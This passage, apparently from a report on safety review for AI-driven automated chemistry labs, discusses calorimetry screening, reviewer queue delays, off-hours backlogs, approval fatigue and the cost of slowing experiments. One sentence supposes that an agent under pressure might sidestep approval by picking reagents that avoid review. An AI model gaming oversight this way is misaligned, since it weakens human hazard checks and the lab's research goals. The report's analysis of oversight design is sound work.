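Automated calorimetry is more promising. Some commercial calorimeters can run a tray of several dozen samples unattended, so a laboratory could load a day's mixtures in the evening. At about an hour per sample, plus time to cool down, one instrument might screen 15 to 20 samples a day. That would cover most of the 20 tests in the example if a quick screen were enough. Mixtures that looked unstable would still need longer tests. A person or another robot would also have to seal each sample in a pressure-resistant cell.

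The laboratory could instead measure heat in the wells themselves with an infrared camera. In a 50-microlitre well with 0.1 moles of reactant per litre, a reaction that releases 100 kilojoules per mole gives off 0.5 joules. Released all at once, that heat would warm the mixture by nearly 6 °C, which the camera could easily detect. Over an hour, it would average only 0.14 milliwatts, and most of it would leak into the plate. The camera would therefore be useful for finding fast reactions, but it could miss a slow one that would be dangerous in a large vessel. It also wouldn't show how the mixture behaves at 150 °C.

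Over time, such measurements might improve the automatic checks. Molecule.one trained a model on its own reaction data and asked it to pick the 50 most promising of 100 Suzuki couplings that used unfamiliar building blocks. About 87% of its picks gave a yield above 10%, compared with 60% of those picked by three chemists with doctorates. The company measures what each reaction produces, which doesn't show how much heat it releases. If laboratories recorded heat as routinely as yield, a model might learn to predict hazards too. However, it would have few examples to learn from, because serious hazards are much rarer than poor yields.

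### Queues, nights and weekends

Enough reviewers on average can still mean long waits. If requests arrive at random and one expert handles them in turn, a standard formula gives the average time from request to answer:

waiting time including the review = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − requests per hour)

An expert who averages 30 minutes per review can do two an hour. If one request arrives each hour, an answer takes an hour on average. At 1.8 requests an hour it takes five hours, and at 1.9 it takes ten. At two or more, the queue keeps growing. These figures assume that review times vary a lot, and more regular ones would shorten the wait. Still, keeping the expert 95% busy would cause most of the delay, so a laboratory that wants quick answers has to pay for some idle reviewer time.

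The agent also keeps working after the experts go home. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock. If 100 requests arrive evenly over each 24 hours, two-thirds come outside an eight-hour working day. About 267 would pile up between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, and reviewing them would take about 133 hours. A laboratory could ask a student to review requests from home, but a tired student on a phone would do this less well than a chemist with the hazard data.

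It makes more sense to hold only the experiments that need review and let the rest continue. If three wells in a plate of 96 use a new reagent, the robot can leave them empty and run the other 93. However, results from different days may not be directly comparable. Waiting can also be hazardous, since a prepared solution may decompose or form peroxides overnight. The laboratory should hold an experiment before preparing its ingredients and set a time after which it discards anything already mixed.

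An agent under pressure to produce results might avoid these delays by choosing reagents that don't need approval. The reviewers would have less work, but the laboratory would learn less about new chemistry, which may be why it bought the agent.

### Reviewing the next round early

Experts can also review the next round while the current one runs. Formica and colleagues note that analysing hundreds of samples may take longer than making them and leave the robots idle. A review finished in that time adds no delay. Canty and colleagues point out that when results arrive slowly, the planning software may have to propose several rounds before it gets feedback. Reviewers could see those plans early.

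Reviewing several versions of a round in advance wastes some of the experts' work. Suppose a campaign has ten rounds of 16 hours, and each review takes four hours. If the experts review each round only after the previous one ends, the campaign takes 200 hours. If the agent instead submits three possible versions of each later round in advance, and the experts review all three in time, the campaign takes 164 hours. The laboratory saves 36 hours, but the experts spend 72 extra hours reviewing versions that it never runs. This might suit a company with expensive robots and several chemists, but not a university group with one overworked supervisor.

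An early approval should also depend on the current round going as expected. If round four produces unexplained gas, the approval for round five may rest on a mistake, even if the recipe for round five hasn't changed. The software should suspend that approval until someone has explained the gas.

### Approval fatigue

In the example, experts receive 100 requests a day, of which at most two are hazardous. An expert who approved everything without reading it would be right at least 98% of the time and would probably hear no complaints for weeks. Even a conscientious person finds it hard to stay alert under those conditions. Psychologists have found that people searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People reviewing reaction plans seem likely to have the same problem, although the task is different.

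If fatigue raised the overall miss rate from 10% to 30%, a hazardous proposal would pass review every 1.7 days instead of every five. That could easily cancel the benefit of sending more proposals to experts.

Sorting requests better helps more than telling reviewers to concentrate. If the software could cut the requests from 100 a day to 20 without losing either of the two hazardous ones, one request in ten would be hazardous. The experts would have more time for each request and more reason to expect a problem. The planted test proposals would also help, because reviewers would regularly find something. The form could also show the approval button only after the reviewer names the worst credible outcome, though people may start pasting in the same answer.

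Grouped reviews reduce fatigue because ten recipes a day are few enough for a chemist to remember and discuss with a colleague.

### Is a slower laboratory acceptable?

Robots account for little of the time in recent projects. OpenAI's project took three months from the first prompt to sharing results with independent experts, but its 10,080 reactions would occupy Molecule.one's laboratory for only about six days at its stated capacity. A two-day hazard review at the start would have lengthened that project by about 2%, and Molecule.one's 31-day nitrogen-deletion project by about 6%.

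A review may also prevent wasted experiments. If someone had noticed the incompatible starting materials in that project, the chemists could have used most of the 384 wells for something more informative. An accident would also delay work far longer than a review would. If a fire closed Molecule.one's laboratory for three months, the company would lose the capacity for about 156,000 reactions.

The objection that review slows the laboratory is much stronger when review happens in small pieces. The 10,080 reactions would fill 105 plates of 96 wells. Waiting half a day for approval of each plate in turn would add more than 50 days to the project, mostly to review chemistry that somebody had already approved. Delays like that give people a reason to bypass the system.

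Stricter rules for automated experiments than for manual ones could make the work more dangerous. Robots keep chemists away from some of the hazards, and if automated experiments needed days of approval while manual ones needed none, some chemists would go back to doing them by hand. The same rules should therefore apply to the same chemistry, whether a person or a machine proposes or performs it.

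A few days' delay seems well worth accepting for a new campaign, a new reaction class or a move from wells to flasks, but it is much harder to justify for running a reviewed recipe in another well. The laboratory should also accept an open-ended delay when nobody can supply a missing measurement, because the reviewers don't yet know what they would be approving.
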